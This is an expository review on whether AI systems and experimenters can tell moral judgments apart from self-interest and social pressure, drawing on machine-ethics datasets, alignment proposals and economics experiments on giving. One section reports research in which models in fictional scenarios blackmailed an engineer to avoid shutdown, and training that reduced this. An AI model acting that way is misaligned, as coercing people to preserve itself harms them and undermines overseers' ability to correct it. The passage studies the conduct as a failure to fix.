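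Alizadeh and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, it reached at least 81 percent accuracy with every model. It beat the chatbot versions of the same models, even when their prompts included many human-labelled examples, and roughly matched models the researchers had trained on human labels. On the everyday morality questions from ETHICS, it raised the accuracy of the base model Mistral 7B from 67 to 96 percent. On duty and justice, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from just under 80 to 94 percent.

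Gains were smallest on the questions about well-being, where Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 52 to 60 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. But these questions only ask which of two events is more pleasant, such as an afternoon of hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle or one that tires him out enough for a nap. A low score on them is therefore weak evidence about utilitarian reasoning.

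Another test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to see whether the models would deny some groups their rights. Chatbots answered wrongly 9.85 percent of the time on average, compared with 4.1 percent for the new method. All the models made fewer errors when a sentence said a group "should have" a right instead of "has" it. The researchers conclude that the models have learned people's aspirations. The sentences with "has" may also be partly about law. A model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be correctly describing the country's rules, but the test counts this answer as bias.

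The method can also help train an assistant. The researchers used the model's own labels for 4,000 claims to start training a reward model, which reached 71 to 75 percent accuracy, close to that of a reward model based on human labels. An assistant trained with the first reward model won 71.7 percent of comparisons against an assistant trained with the second.

These results suggest that language models absorb a lot of ordinary moral opinion from text, and that researchers can extract it with little effort. But people still had to separate moral judgments from other motives, because they wrote the text that the models learned from, and crowdworkers wrote the claims and the answers used to score accuracy. The method might also have found a different concept, such as "most people would disapprove of this". In ETHICS, that concept would give nearly the same answers as "this is wrong", because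 the researchers kept only cases on which people agreed. Distinguishing the two would require cases where most people disapprove of something harmless, such as an interfaith marriage in a town where most people oppose it, and someone would have to judge that the majority is mistaken.

Most tests of machine ethics have this limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that they mainly test whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios.

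### Verdicts with reasons attached

A verdict is more informative if the person giving it also explains it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses such explanations from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each reply gives a verdict and usually a reason. The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. They had a language model retell each story without the forum's style, and discarded any retelling that the model could still link to the forum, in case the models they wanted to test had memorised the original post. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 for each dilemma.

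In one dilemma, a parent of two can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. One person replies that the parent is in the right, because parents owe more to their children than to a brother. Two others reply that the parent is in the wrong, but one thinks family comes first and the other thinks the parent should set an example for the children. These two might no longer agree if the brother were a cousin, or if the children were too young to notice, but no one could tell this from their verdicts alone.

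Russo and colleagues asked ten language models to judge each dilemma as many times as there were human replies. They compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of each model's answers that did. The two shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points for the best single models, and pooling all the models' answers reduced the difference to 22 points. The models did well where people agreed, but even the best often gave nearly the same verdict every time on dilemmas that split people almost evenly. The models included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which are now old, so current ones may do better.

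The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The researchers grouped the values mentioned in both sets of reasons into 60 kinds. Ten values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

To correct this, Russo and colleagues first measured how often people appeal to each value on a given topic, such as family or work. They then drew random sets of values in those proportions and prompted the models to judge the dilemma with one set at a time. The difference between people's verdicts and the models' fell from 22 to 8 points. On 300 dilemmas they had not used to build the method, it fell from 24 to 11. The models could apparently argue from the less common values but rarely did so unless prompted.

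People's stated reasons were not purely moral, however. The list of 60 "moral values" includes convenience, prosperity and self-care, and people appealed to all of these more often than the models did. Someone who writes that a favour for a cousin would be inconvenient may be giving a selfish reason, or may be making the moral point that nobody has a duty to go to that much trouble for a cousin. Five annotators helped to settle the list, but anyone using it to isolate moral reasons would still have to decide whether convenience counts as one. The data also come from users of a single English-language forum, who may reason differently from people who would never ask strangers to judge them.

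### The case against machines that give verdicts

Talat and colleagues would object to Delphi even if its labels were purely moral. A dataset of judgments can describe what a population thinks, as a survey does. But when a system answers "it's wrong", the user receives an instruction about what not to do, whatever the designers intended. At best, the system predicts how the people in its data would have answered at the time.

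They compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was nearly right. That worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. In parts of Europe most people are prejudiced against Roma, and a model that learns from their judgments could inherit the prejudice. Societies have corrected such views because some people disagreed and argued, but nobody can argue with an average. It is also unclear who would be responsible for the model's mistakes, since the crowdworkers don't control the verdicts it derives from theirs.

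Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that starting from many people's judgments of simple cases reduces the influence of the researchers' own values but cannot remove it. They present the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people thought, most of them educated white Americans, and don't endorse those judgments. They also agree that crowds share prejudices, and propose to address this by combining the judgments with general principles, following Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium.

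This would help with prejudice, but it would give up some of the neutrality that Jiang and colleagues claim for their approach. Somebody has to choose the principles and decide when they override the crowd's judgments, as Davis observed about machines that try to follow Rawls's method.

Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that work like a seat belt, which protects people without understanding ethics. This is good advice for many machines, but it doesn't help with an assistant that handles someone's donations, because any method of choosing between a hospital and a donkey sanctuary reflects some view of what matters. Their point that people must be able to dispute the standards an AI system follows is harder to answer. To dispute the standards, people need to be able to read them, which they can't do when the standards are stored as a model's millions of learned numbers.

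### Preferences, interests and values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks what an AI system should be aligned with. The table shows how four of the targets he distinguishes apply to the householder who gives at the door because she cannot bear to refuse.

| Target | What it means | What her assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Pay whoever asks most insistently |
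| Ideal preferences | What she would want if she were rational and well informed | Give less often, but to a hospital that uses the money well |
| Interests | What is good for her | Put the money into her pension |
| Values | What is morally right, as she or her society sees it | Give as much as she or her society thinks she ought to |

Gabriel argues that revealed preferences are a poor guide for AI because people choose things that harm themselves or others, and because people with few opportunities learn to want little. Relying on better-informed preferences solves only part of this, since a well-informed person can still be cruel. Serving one person's interests leaves out everyone else's. Gabriel therefore favours aligning AI with values, but people disagree about these, so he looks for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair.

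One way to find such principles is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing what place they will have in it. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor can't favour the rich out of self-interest. The veil therefore removes one of the motives that observers find hard to separate, by changing the question people are asked instead of analysing their answers. But real people who try the exercise know who they are, and may still favour rules that suit them. The veil also doesn't remove prejudice about which lives are worth living.

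### Extrapolated wishes

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed an ambitious version of ideal preferences called coherent extrapolated volition. An extremely capable AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these wishes agreed.

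The appeal to the people we wish we were might help separate moral motives from others. If the householder is ashamed of giving only to avoid awkwardness, she wishes she were someone who would not give for that reason, so the system could ignore her embarrassment without anyone else having to condemn it. But people's wishes about themselves also mix moral and other motives. A man may wish he cared less about others because he thinks it would make him rich, and the system would need some reason not to act on that wish.

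The designers would also have to decide what counts as an improvement and whose wishes to include. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the proposal leaves such choices open, including whether to count people with severe dementia, and that a system based only on human wishes might treat animals badly. Christiano's problem of modelling mistakes is harder here, because the system would have to predict how people would change if they stopped making them. Nobody knows how to do this calculation, so the proposal is useful mainly as a description of what one might want from a system that could do it.

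### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

People already treat professionals this way. An accountant has to be honest, keep her client's affairs confidential, follow his reasonable instructions and refuse to commit fraud for him, but she does not need a theory of what he ultimately values. An assistant that manages donations could have similar duties, and could fulfil them without knowing why the householder gave twenty euros last winter. It might have to ask her what she wants to support, tell her how the charities spend their money, and give her a day to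 think before it pays anyone who has pressed her for a gift.

This proposal does more than the others to avoid the problem of separating motives, but it can't avoid it completely, because the people who negotiate the standards have motives of their own. Charities that raise most of their money at the door would oppose the day's delay and might say it harms sick children. The company that sells the assistant may want a rule that keeps customers using it. These motives may not matter much if the standards only have to be acceptable to everyone, since people can keep a fair bargain they made for selfish reasons. But if some parties have much more power than others, someone has to make a moral judgment about whether the bargain was fair.

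### The law as a guide

Law is the largest existing body of agreed norms. John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) argues that AI systems should learn from it because it turns disputed values into written instructions through public procedures. Legislators can change the law, and courts explain how to apply general standards such as reasonable care to particular cases. A system that follows the law also does not have to choose between moral theories.

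Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They argue that to follow the spirit of the law, a system would already need to understand ideas such as the care a reasonable person would take. The law also permits things that people should not do. They mention a girl of about five whom the military analyst Paul Scharre encountered scouting for the Taliban. Even if the law allowed a machine to kill her, it would not follow that the machine should.

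Statutes, like gifts, come from mixed motives. Legislators vote for a bill because they believe in it, because a donor wants it, or because their party will help them with another bill. The text doesn't record their reasons, and judges' moral views may then affect how they interpret it. An AI system can therefore obey a law without having learned anything about morality. This makes law poor evidence of what people think is right, though it is still a good source of limits on what a system may do.

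### Written principles and the reasons behind them

AI companies now use written norms and stated judgments together. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports experiments on whether teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself, helps.

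Researchers put models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

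A likely explanation is that many motives could produce the same refusal. An assistant might decline to blackmail an engineer because blackmail is wrong, because its instructions forbid it, or because the situation looks like a test. A model trained only on the refusal could learn any of these patterns, and they lead to different behaviour in new situations. Explaining the refusal rules some of them out. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and the instructions they used to produce the explanations may have improved the answers in other ways. But the result supports the idea that models can learn something from stated reasons that they can't learn from behaviour alone.

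An even more efficient method used conversations in which a person, not the AI system, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This worked as well as the best training on the temptations themselves, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also behaved better in a broader set of tests. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, the rate of unethical behaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

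In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These reasons are the explanations a model gives its user. The researchers did not train it on private reasoning. A model could learn to give good explanations without acting on them, as a person can. Kutasov and colleagues found some sign of a gap, since the trained models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The researchers also warn that their tests cover only certain kinds of misconduct, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

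Better test scores may not carry over to other situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on situations very similar to the tests, the scores improved but the results of separate audits did not. Teaching a model reasons seems to help it generalise, but that does not prove it has learned the principle the researchers intended.

This kind of training also doesn't try to discover what people think is right. Anthropic decided what to put in the constitution, and Claude wrote much of the text that applies it to particular cases. A company might tell its assistant not to recommend drug doses because it worries about patients or about lawsuits, and the rule would read the same either way. If the company publishes its reasons, critics can at least check whether they justify the rule.

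The public can also help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on them. This gives more people a say, but a vote for a principle doesn't show why someone voted for it. A judge who votes for a rule that AI systems must never replace human judgment may believe in human dignity or may want to keep his job.

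## Can experiments tell moral concern from self-interest and social pressure?

The same vote or gift can have different motives, but an experimenter can change one circumstance, hold the rest fixed, and see who behaves differently. Economists have studied generosity this way since the 1980s and can now separate some motives fairly well, especially the wish to look good from the wish to help. They have had less success isolating conscience, which tends to be counted partly as "altruism" and partly as "social pressure".

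### Why gifts to strangers looked like altruism

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from dictator games, where one player alone decides how to divide some money. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) recounts the early findings. In 1986, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students whether they would split $20 evenly with another student or keep $18 of it, and three-quarters chose the even split. That choice was hypothetical, but when Forsythe and colleagues used real money in 1994, dictators still gave away about a fifth of it on average. Later studies usually found that more than 60 percent of dictators gave something.

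Economists interpreted these gifts as altruism by ruling out other motives. The players are strangers who meet once and never learn each other's names, so the recipient can't return a favour or take revenge, and the giver seems to have nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. That left concern for the other player or for fairness. Economists therefore wrote formulas in which people value others' payoffs as well as their own, like the ones Stanley and colleagues fitted to their students' choices.

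List found this explanation odd because students around the world send cash to anonymous strangers in laboratories, yet people hardly ever do so anywhere else.

### When dictators can also take

List recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland and put dictators and recipients in separate rooms. Every player got $5, and each dictator got another $5 to divide. In the ordinary version, the dictator could only give. In a second version, the dictator could also take up to $1 of the recipient's money, and in a third, up to $5. In the fourth, players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

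| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The share of givers halved when dictators also had the option to take a dollar. If dictators gave only because they cared how much each player ended up with, that option should hardly have affected the givers, since someone who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing can still give $2. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that only about 20 percent took the dollar. That leaves about 45 percent who neither gave nor took, compared with 29 percent who gave nothing in the ordinary version.

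This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, whose usual exponential formula implies that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the old ones. Here the odds of giving something rather than nothing fell from about 2.4 to less than 1. The samples are small, but a learner using the formula would infer that the two groups had different values, even though they came from the same student body and differed only in the options they had.

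List suggests that the available options change what counts as decent behaviour, though he does not claim to have identified the mechanism. Giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do in the ordinary game, but it looks restrained when she could have taken $5. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the results, since dictators who could take $5 took only about half of that on average. When the money was earned, two-thirds neither gave nor took. They may have thought it wrong to take what someone had worked for, or just expected more disapproval for it, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

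Capraro and colleagues report that two other teams obtained similar results by also letting dictators take money from the recipient. A related finding, that dictators are more generous when the money starts out in the recipient's hands, has held up less well. Some experiments found this effect, but several later ones did not.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators in a dictator game choose between two options. In the baseline version, the dictators knew what each option would do to the other player. In other versions, they had an excuse to be selfish because they could leave themselves or the recipient uncertain about this, and they were significantly less generous. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people behave fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

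People may act fairly to look good to others or to think well of themselves, and only the first motive is social pressure. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the ignorance experiment under double-blind conditions, designed so that not even the experimenters could connect a choice with a person. Participants could still avoid learning the consequences for the other player by not clicking a button, and many did. Fair behaviour declined as before. If nobody else could find out what they had done, these participants were probably protecting their opinion of themselves.

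It is hard to say whether a person who avoids learning how her choice would affect the recipient has a moral motive. If she simply cared about the recipient, she would want to know, but if she had no moral view about the matter, she would have no reason to avoid finding out.

### A day's warning at the door

The best field study, *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012), closely resembles the case of the householder and the collector. Between April and October 2008, the researchers sent collectors to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew.

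The researchers randomly varied, from street to street, how much warning households got before a collector visited. Some households got none. Others got a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and collectors did not knock if the box was ticked.

If people give because they like giving, a warning should lead more donors to answer the door, and the box should make no difference. If they give because they can't bear to refuse, a warning should lead them to avoid answering, and the box should make avoiding the request easier.

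Some people did avoid the collectors when warned. Without a warning, about 41 percent of households opened the door. The flyer reduced this by roughly a tenth, and the flyer with the box by roughly a quarter. The plain flyer had almost no effect on the share of households that gave, as one would expect if willing donors who made sure to be home replaced reluctant donors who avoided the collector. The box reduced the share giving to the hospital by 28 percent from a baseline of 7 percent, and the share giving to the research centre by 40 percent from a baseline of 5 percent. Nearly all the lost gifts were $10 or less. People could also have given by post or online without meeting a collector, but only one household did.

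The evidence that giving fell is weaker than the evidence that people hid. In the raw data, the share giving to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9 percent) than with no flyer (6.8 percent). The researchers found a fall only after adjusting for differences between collectors, days and streets, which was reasonable because they had not run every version in every period. Even then, the fall is statistically clear only when they combine the two charities.

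### Putting a price on refusal

To estimate how much of the giving came from each motive, DellaVigna and colleagues needed a formula for what a visit is worth to the person who opens the door. With their estimates for the hospital filled in, and staying out of the way counted as zero, it is:

value = a · log((10.6 + g) / 10.6) − g − 0.375 · (10 − g)

Here g is the gift in dollars and a is the donor's altruism towards the hospital. The logarithm makes each extra dollar less satisfying to give than the one before, and −g is the money she gives up. The last term represents social pressure, which applies only to gifts below $10. She loses 37.5 cents of well-being for every dollar she falls short of $10, so giving nothing lowers her well-being by $3.75. The researchers picked $10 because it was the median gift, and estimated the other numbers from the data.

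The table applies the formula to five imaginary householders, each of whom gives whatever suits her best once she has opened the door.

| Altruism (a) | Gift without social pressure | Gift at the door | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 |
| 8 | $0 | $2.20 | −$3.62 |
| 12 | $1.40 | $8.60 | −$2.00 |
| 18 | $7.40 | $10.00 | +$1.96 |
| 25 | $14.40 | $14.40 | +$7.05 |

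The middle householder likes the hospital and would give it a little money unprompted, but when a collector comes to the door she gives six times as much and wishes she had been out. An observer would overestimate her generosity from the gift alone and underestimate it from her avoidance of collectors alone.

In the model, social pressure doesn't affect gifts above $10, so their size and number show how altruism varies among households. The signs of pressure are people hiding from the fundraiser and gifts clustering at $10. To estimate that pressure in dollars from how many people hid, the researchers had to know how readily people change their plans for a given sum. They asked about 11,900 other households in the area to complete surveys of varying length and pay, and counted how many more people opened the door when the flyer promised more money. They then looked for the values in the model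 that best reproduced all the results together.

By the study's estimates, about three-quarters of households felt no altruism towards either charity. Refusing was as unpleasant as losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. About 75 percent of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only 52 percent were glad of the visit. On average, a visit left a household the equivalent of $1.10 worse off and brought the hospital 24 cents after the collector's wages.

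These figures depend on assumptions about how altruism varies in the population. Under two other reasonable assumptions, the estimated cost of refusing the hospital is $2.42 or $5.00 instead of $3.75. A model with no social pressure fits the data more than four times as badly, so we can be much more confident that social pressure exists than that it costs $3.75.

Both motives are broader than their names suggest. DellaVigna and colleagues say they did not design the study to separate concern for the charity from the warm glow or prestige of giving, so "altruism" covers all three. "Social pressure" covers anything that makes refusing in person unpleasant. For one householder that may be the collector's disappointed face. Another may believe it is wrong to turn away someone asking for help for sick children, and tick the box so that nobody will ask. She is acting on a moral judgment, or at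 least avoiding having to, but her choice would count as social pressure in the model.

### The wish to look fair

If social pressure depends on what other people can infer about a decision-maker, an experimenter can vary that pressure by making it harder for them to infer anything. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, did this with a dictator game in which chance sometimes made the decision.

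In their model, a dictator cares about the money she keeps, how fair other people think she is, and how far the split departs from equality. People differ in how much they mind an unequal split, and each person's degree of concern is known only to her. The model explains why so many people give exactly half, which a love of fairness cannot easily explain by itself. As a split approaches equality, the remaining unfairness becomes trivial, but giving another dollar still costs a dollar, so someone who cared only about money and fairness would normally give slightly less than half. With an audience, giving slightly less would mark her as not quite willing to be fair. People who care somewhat less about fairness therefore also give half, to pass for people who care more.

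In the experiment, pairs of students split $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each recipient got, but not whether the dictator had chosen that amount. Chance sometimes set the split instead, with a probability that the researchers announced in advance. In one condition, these chance splits gave one player $1 and the other $19, and each player was equally likely to get the $1.

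When chance never intervened, 69 percent of dictators in this condition gave exactly half and 3 percent gave exactly $1. When it intervened three times out of four, 34 percent gave half and 48 percent gave $1. In the other condition, where chance left the unlucky player with nothing, more dictators gave nothing when chance intervened more often.

Hardly anyone thinks $1 out of $20 is fair, and a selfish person would give nothing, so the most plausible reason to give $1 is that it looks like bad luck. The 34 percent who still gave half are harder to interpret. They may have acted on principle, but recipients knew that an even split could only have come from the dictator, so someone who badly wanted to look fair also had a strong reason to give half. Because the researchers deliberately put dictators in front of an audience, the results don't show how much image matters to people who are alone.

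### Different ideas of what is fair

The studies described so far treat fairness as a single thing. But a person who keeps 60 percent may believe in equal shares and selfishly take more, or may think she earned 60 percent. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) tried to estimate what people think is fair together with how much weight they give it.

Each of 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school received 300 kroner, about $50, to invest in two games with different partners. A random draw determined whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. Each partner then proposed how to divide what they had produced together. The researchers considered three ideals of fairness. Strict egalitarians think everyone should get the same. Libertarians think people should get what they produced. Liberal egalitarians think people should answer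 for their choices but not their luck, so each person's share should be proportional to what they invested.

The formula for what a proposal is worth to the person who makes it, leaving out a random term for inconsistency, is:

V = γ · y − β · (y − m)² / (2X)

Here X is the total and y is the amount she keeps. The amount she thinks she deserves is m, which depends on her ideal. The weight she puts on money is γ, and β is the weight she puts on fairness. Because the formula squares the gap between y and m, small departures from her ideal bother her very little and large ones a great deal. The best proposal for her is therefore to keep her fair share plus something extra:

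y = m + (γ / β) · X

Suppose a student's 100 kroner doubles to 200 and her partner's 200 quadruples to 800. She keeps 600 of the 1,000. Any of the three ideals can explain her choice, depending on how selfish we assume she is. In her other game, she and her partner both invest 200 at the low rate and produce 800 together. All three ideals now give her 400, so anything she keeps beyond that is selfishness.

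| Her ideal | Fair share in first game | Selfishness (γ/β) that explains keeping 600 | What she would then keep in second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 500 | 0.10 | 480 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 333 | 0.27 | 613 |
| Libertarian | 200 | 0.40 | 720 |

The second game could show which ideal she holds if her ideal and her selfishness stay the same and she calculates exactly. Real students mostly proposed multiples of 100 kroner and were not that consistent. Cappelen and colleagues therefore say they cannot classify individuals, and instead estimate how common each ideal was in the group: 43.5 percent were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. Three-quarters of the students offered less than any of the ideals required, so self-interest made it hard to see which ideal they held.

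This study comes closer than the others to recovering the content of a moral judgment from choices, even for people who don't live up to their own standards. It required a list of candidate ideals, drawn up in advance from political philosophy, and situations in which those ideals disagree, because all three imply the same average offer. The researchers reduced social pressure by paying students in a way that hid who had earned what. But β may still include the wish to think well of oneself, and the model does not account for students who adopt whichever ideal earns them the most.

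### Morality as something people try to get around

In these formulas, fairness is one more thing people like and trade off against money. Rabin argues in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995) that morality often works more like a rule that people impose on themselves and then try to get around. For example, people want to know whether food will taste good before they buy it, but they may not want to know whether its producers mistreat their workers.

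Rabin compares two shoppers who enjoy grapes but think buying them may support the exploitation of farm workers. The harm, if real, counts as 1, and eating grapes is worth 0.4 to each of them. The first shopper has a moral preference. She dislikes causing harm and weighs that against her enjoyment, so she buys when she thinks the probability of harm is 40 percent or less. The second has a moral rule. She cares only about eating the grapes, but forbids herself to buy them if the probability is above 40 percent. As long as their beliefs stay fixed, the two shoppers do the same thing.

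Now suppose that both shoppers think there is a 30 percent chance that the grapes cause harm, and that either could find out the truth without effort or expense. The first shopper finds out and buys the grapes only if they are harmless, so she buys 70 percent of the time and never causes harm. The second shopper already thinks she may buy them and doesn't want to learn otherwise, so she doesn't check, always buys, and causes harm 30 percent of the time.

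If they start at 60 percent, the second shopper wants only information that might justify buying. She might ask a greengrocer who reassures most customers. If she can choose her sources perfectly, she will end up at exactly 40 percent and buy two times out of three. The first shopper will again find out the truth and buy only 40 percent of the time.

The two models lead to opposite conclusions about someone who buys grapes without checking the workers' conditions. If morality is a preference, she evidently doesn't care, since anyone who cared would have taken free information, and the facts would not change what she does. If morality is a constraint, she may have avoided the facts because she knew she would have to act on them. Her ignorance is then a sign that she does have a moral view. An AI assistant that used the first model would keep buying the grapes and have no reason to mention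 the workers. Under the second, telling her about them might be enough to make her stop.

The same ambiguity affects the experiments. Dana, Weber and Kuang's dictators behaved much like Rabin's second shopper, and so would a householder who ticks the box because she thinks she must give if anyone asks. List's results also make sense if many dictators follow a rule against choosing the most selfish option, since those who could take money can obey that rule without giving any. A rule might even explain why some dictators give exactly half without an audience, because someone who obeys "split it equally" does not consider whether to keep the last dollar.

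Rabin therefore warns economists that laboratory games may exaggerate how morally people behave in ordinary life, because the games make the consequences of a choice obvious and leave people little room for excuses. But economists may also underestimate how much people would change if they could not avoid the facts. The contrast depends on people not holding themselves to account for what they avoid learning. Rabin shows that if the rule also covers how they gather information, they behave much like people with moral preferences.

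### Evidence for personal norms

Other researchers have studied whether people follow their own standards of right and wrong, whatever the payoffs. Capraro and Perc (2021) review this work in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* and argue that people do. They distinguish these standards, called personal norms, from social norms about what other people approve of or do. A personal norm in this sense is very close to a moral judgment.

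Some of the evidence comes from experiments on lying. In one game, a player can send a false message that would earn each player the same amount of extra money. Someone who cared only about payoffs, her own or anybody else's, would lie, but a significant share of people tell the truth. Generosity or a preference for equality does not explain this, so these people seem to object to lying itself.

Two other experiments in the review bear more directly on social pressure. In a study by Schram and Charness, third parties advised dictators on what people ought to do. The advice made the dictators more generous only when their choices were public. In a study by Capraro and colleagues, people who first stated what they personally thought was morally right gave considerably more in an anonymous dictator game, and the effect carried over to a second game about cooperation. A person's own moral standards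 can affect what she does in private, where other people's standards seem to have little effect.

That is some of the best evidence that moral judgment has an influence separate from social pressure, but it is not conclusive. People who have just told a researcher that giving is right may give in order to seem consistent to the researcher or to themselves. Researchers can pay people for correctly guessing what others approve of, but they can't pay people for honestly reporting their own standards, because they can't check those reports. Personal norms may also be social norms that people absorbed long ago.

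Moral language affects choices too. In one game, people chose between equal payments for three players and unequal payments with a larger total. According to Capraro and colleagues' 2022 review, calling the equal option "more fair" made people more likely to choose it, and calling the unequal option "more generous" made them more likely to choose that one. This suggests that people want to do what is right, but that a single word can affect what they think is right. A system that learned from such choices would need to record the words used to describe the options.

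### Learning from ordinary life

Capraro and Perc suggest that artificial intelligence could use mathematical models of moral preferences. The formulas would be easy to give to a machine, but it would usually lack an experimenter's control over who gets a flyer, who has an audience and what each person knows.

Without that control, differences between circumstances are mixed with differences between people. Charities choose which streets to visit, and householders choose whether to put up a sign that turns collectors away. DellaVigna and colleagues left out households with such a sign. An AI system that compared homes with and without signs would learn mostly about the kind of person who puts one up. Even in the Chicago experiment, where the researchers assigned the flyers, an uneven schedule made the raw figures for the hospital point in the wrong direction. A system without information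 on why some streets got a warning and others did not would be less likely to correct such an error.

An AI system could look for natural experiments. For example, a charity might switch from doorstep collections to letters on the same date everywhere, or a website might stop displaying donors' names. With records from many thousands of homes, the system could compare giving before and after the change and estimate how much of the giving depended on being seen. It would still have to rule out other changes at the time that could explain the difference.

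These methods work much better for populations than for individuals. Detecting a fall in giving of about two percentage points took thousands of households. In a survey by DellaVigna and colleagues in the same area, about half of the respondents remembered three or more charity collectors in the past year. An AI assistant that watched one householder's door would therefore see perhaps three relevant choices a year. If she gave, it could use the population's figures to estimate that there was about an even chance she was glad of the visit. That would help it decide whether to warn her about collectors, but it wouldn't show what she thinks is right.

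People also have more ways to avoid moral questions in ordinary life than in a laboratory. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, an essay on such evasions, points out that people can keep up biased beliefs much more easily when their peers share them, and discusses racial discrimination as a case. If nobody in a town looks into how the grapes they buy are grown, the records contain no informed shopper to compare with the others, and an AI system could mistake the town's reluctance to know for indifference.

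One test based on Rabin's model is to observe how people respond to information they did not seek. If a shopper never checks where her grapes come from, but stops buying them after a friend mentions the farm, she probably had a standard that she was avoiding. If she keeps buying them, she may not have one. The observer would also have to consider how she heard, because after a television report that all her neighbours saw, she might give up grapes because of what they would think.

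## Can a judge's moral views be told apart from the law?

Court decisions are a hard test of whether AI systems can identify moral judgments, even though judges usually have to explain their rulings in writing. A ruling can have many causes. The judge may be following a statute or an earlier ruling, she may think the outcome is just, or it may suit her party. She may also have an election coming up or want to avoid quarreling with colleagues she will work with for years. Whatever her motives, her written opinion will mostly discuss the law, because a ruling that openly rests on anything else invites an appeal.

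Law and morality also overlap. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024), Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues point out that laws deal with moral questions such as abortion and homicide, and that legislators often write laws for moral ends such as racial equality. A judge who sends a robber to prison is doing what the law requires and probably also what she thinks is right, so her ruling does not help an observer tell her legal and moral motives apart. Researchers have instead looked for comparisons that isolate one influence at a time, as the experiments on giving did.

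### Justices and senators

A US Supreme Court justice who votes to keep an old ruling may be following precedent (the Court's earlier decisions) or may just like the ruling. In *Does Legal Doctrine Matter?* (2008), the political scientists Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman tried to separate these motives by comparing justices with politicians. Presidents and members of Congress sometimes say publicly how the Court should decide a case, or whether it decided an old one correctly. Precedent does not bind them, so their positions show what people with particular political views want when they can ignore the law.

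In outline, the method treats a position on a case like this:

support for one side = policy views + w · legal doctrine

Here w is the weight a person gives to the doctrine, and the method assumes that w is zero for politicians. Suppose a justice and a senator agree about every case that has no relevant precedent. In ten other cases, there is a precedent that both dislike. The senator wants the Court to overturn all ten, but the justice votes to keep four. Since their policy views seem the same, the four votes are evidence that the justice gives precedent some weight.

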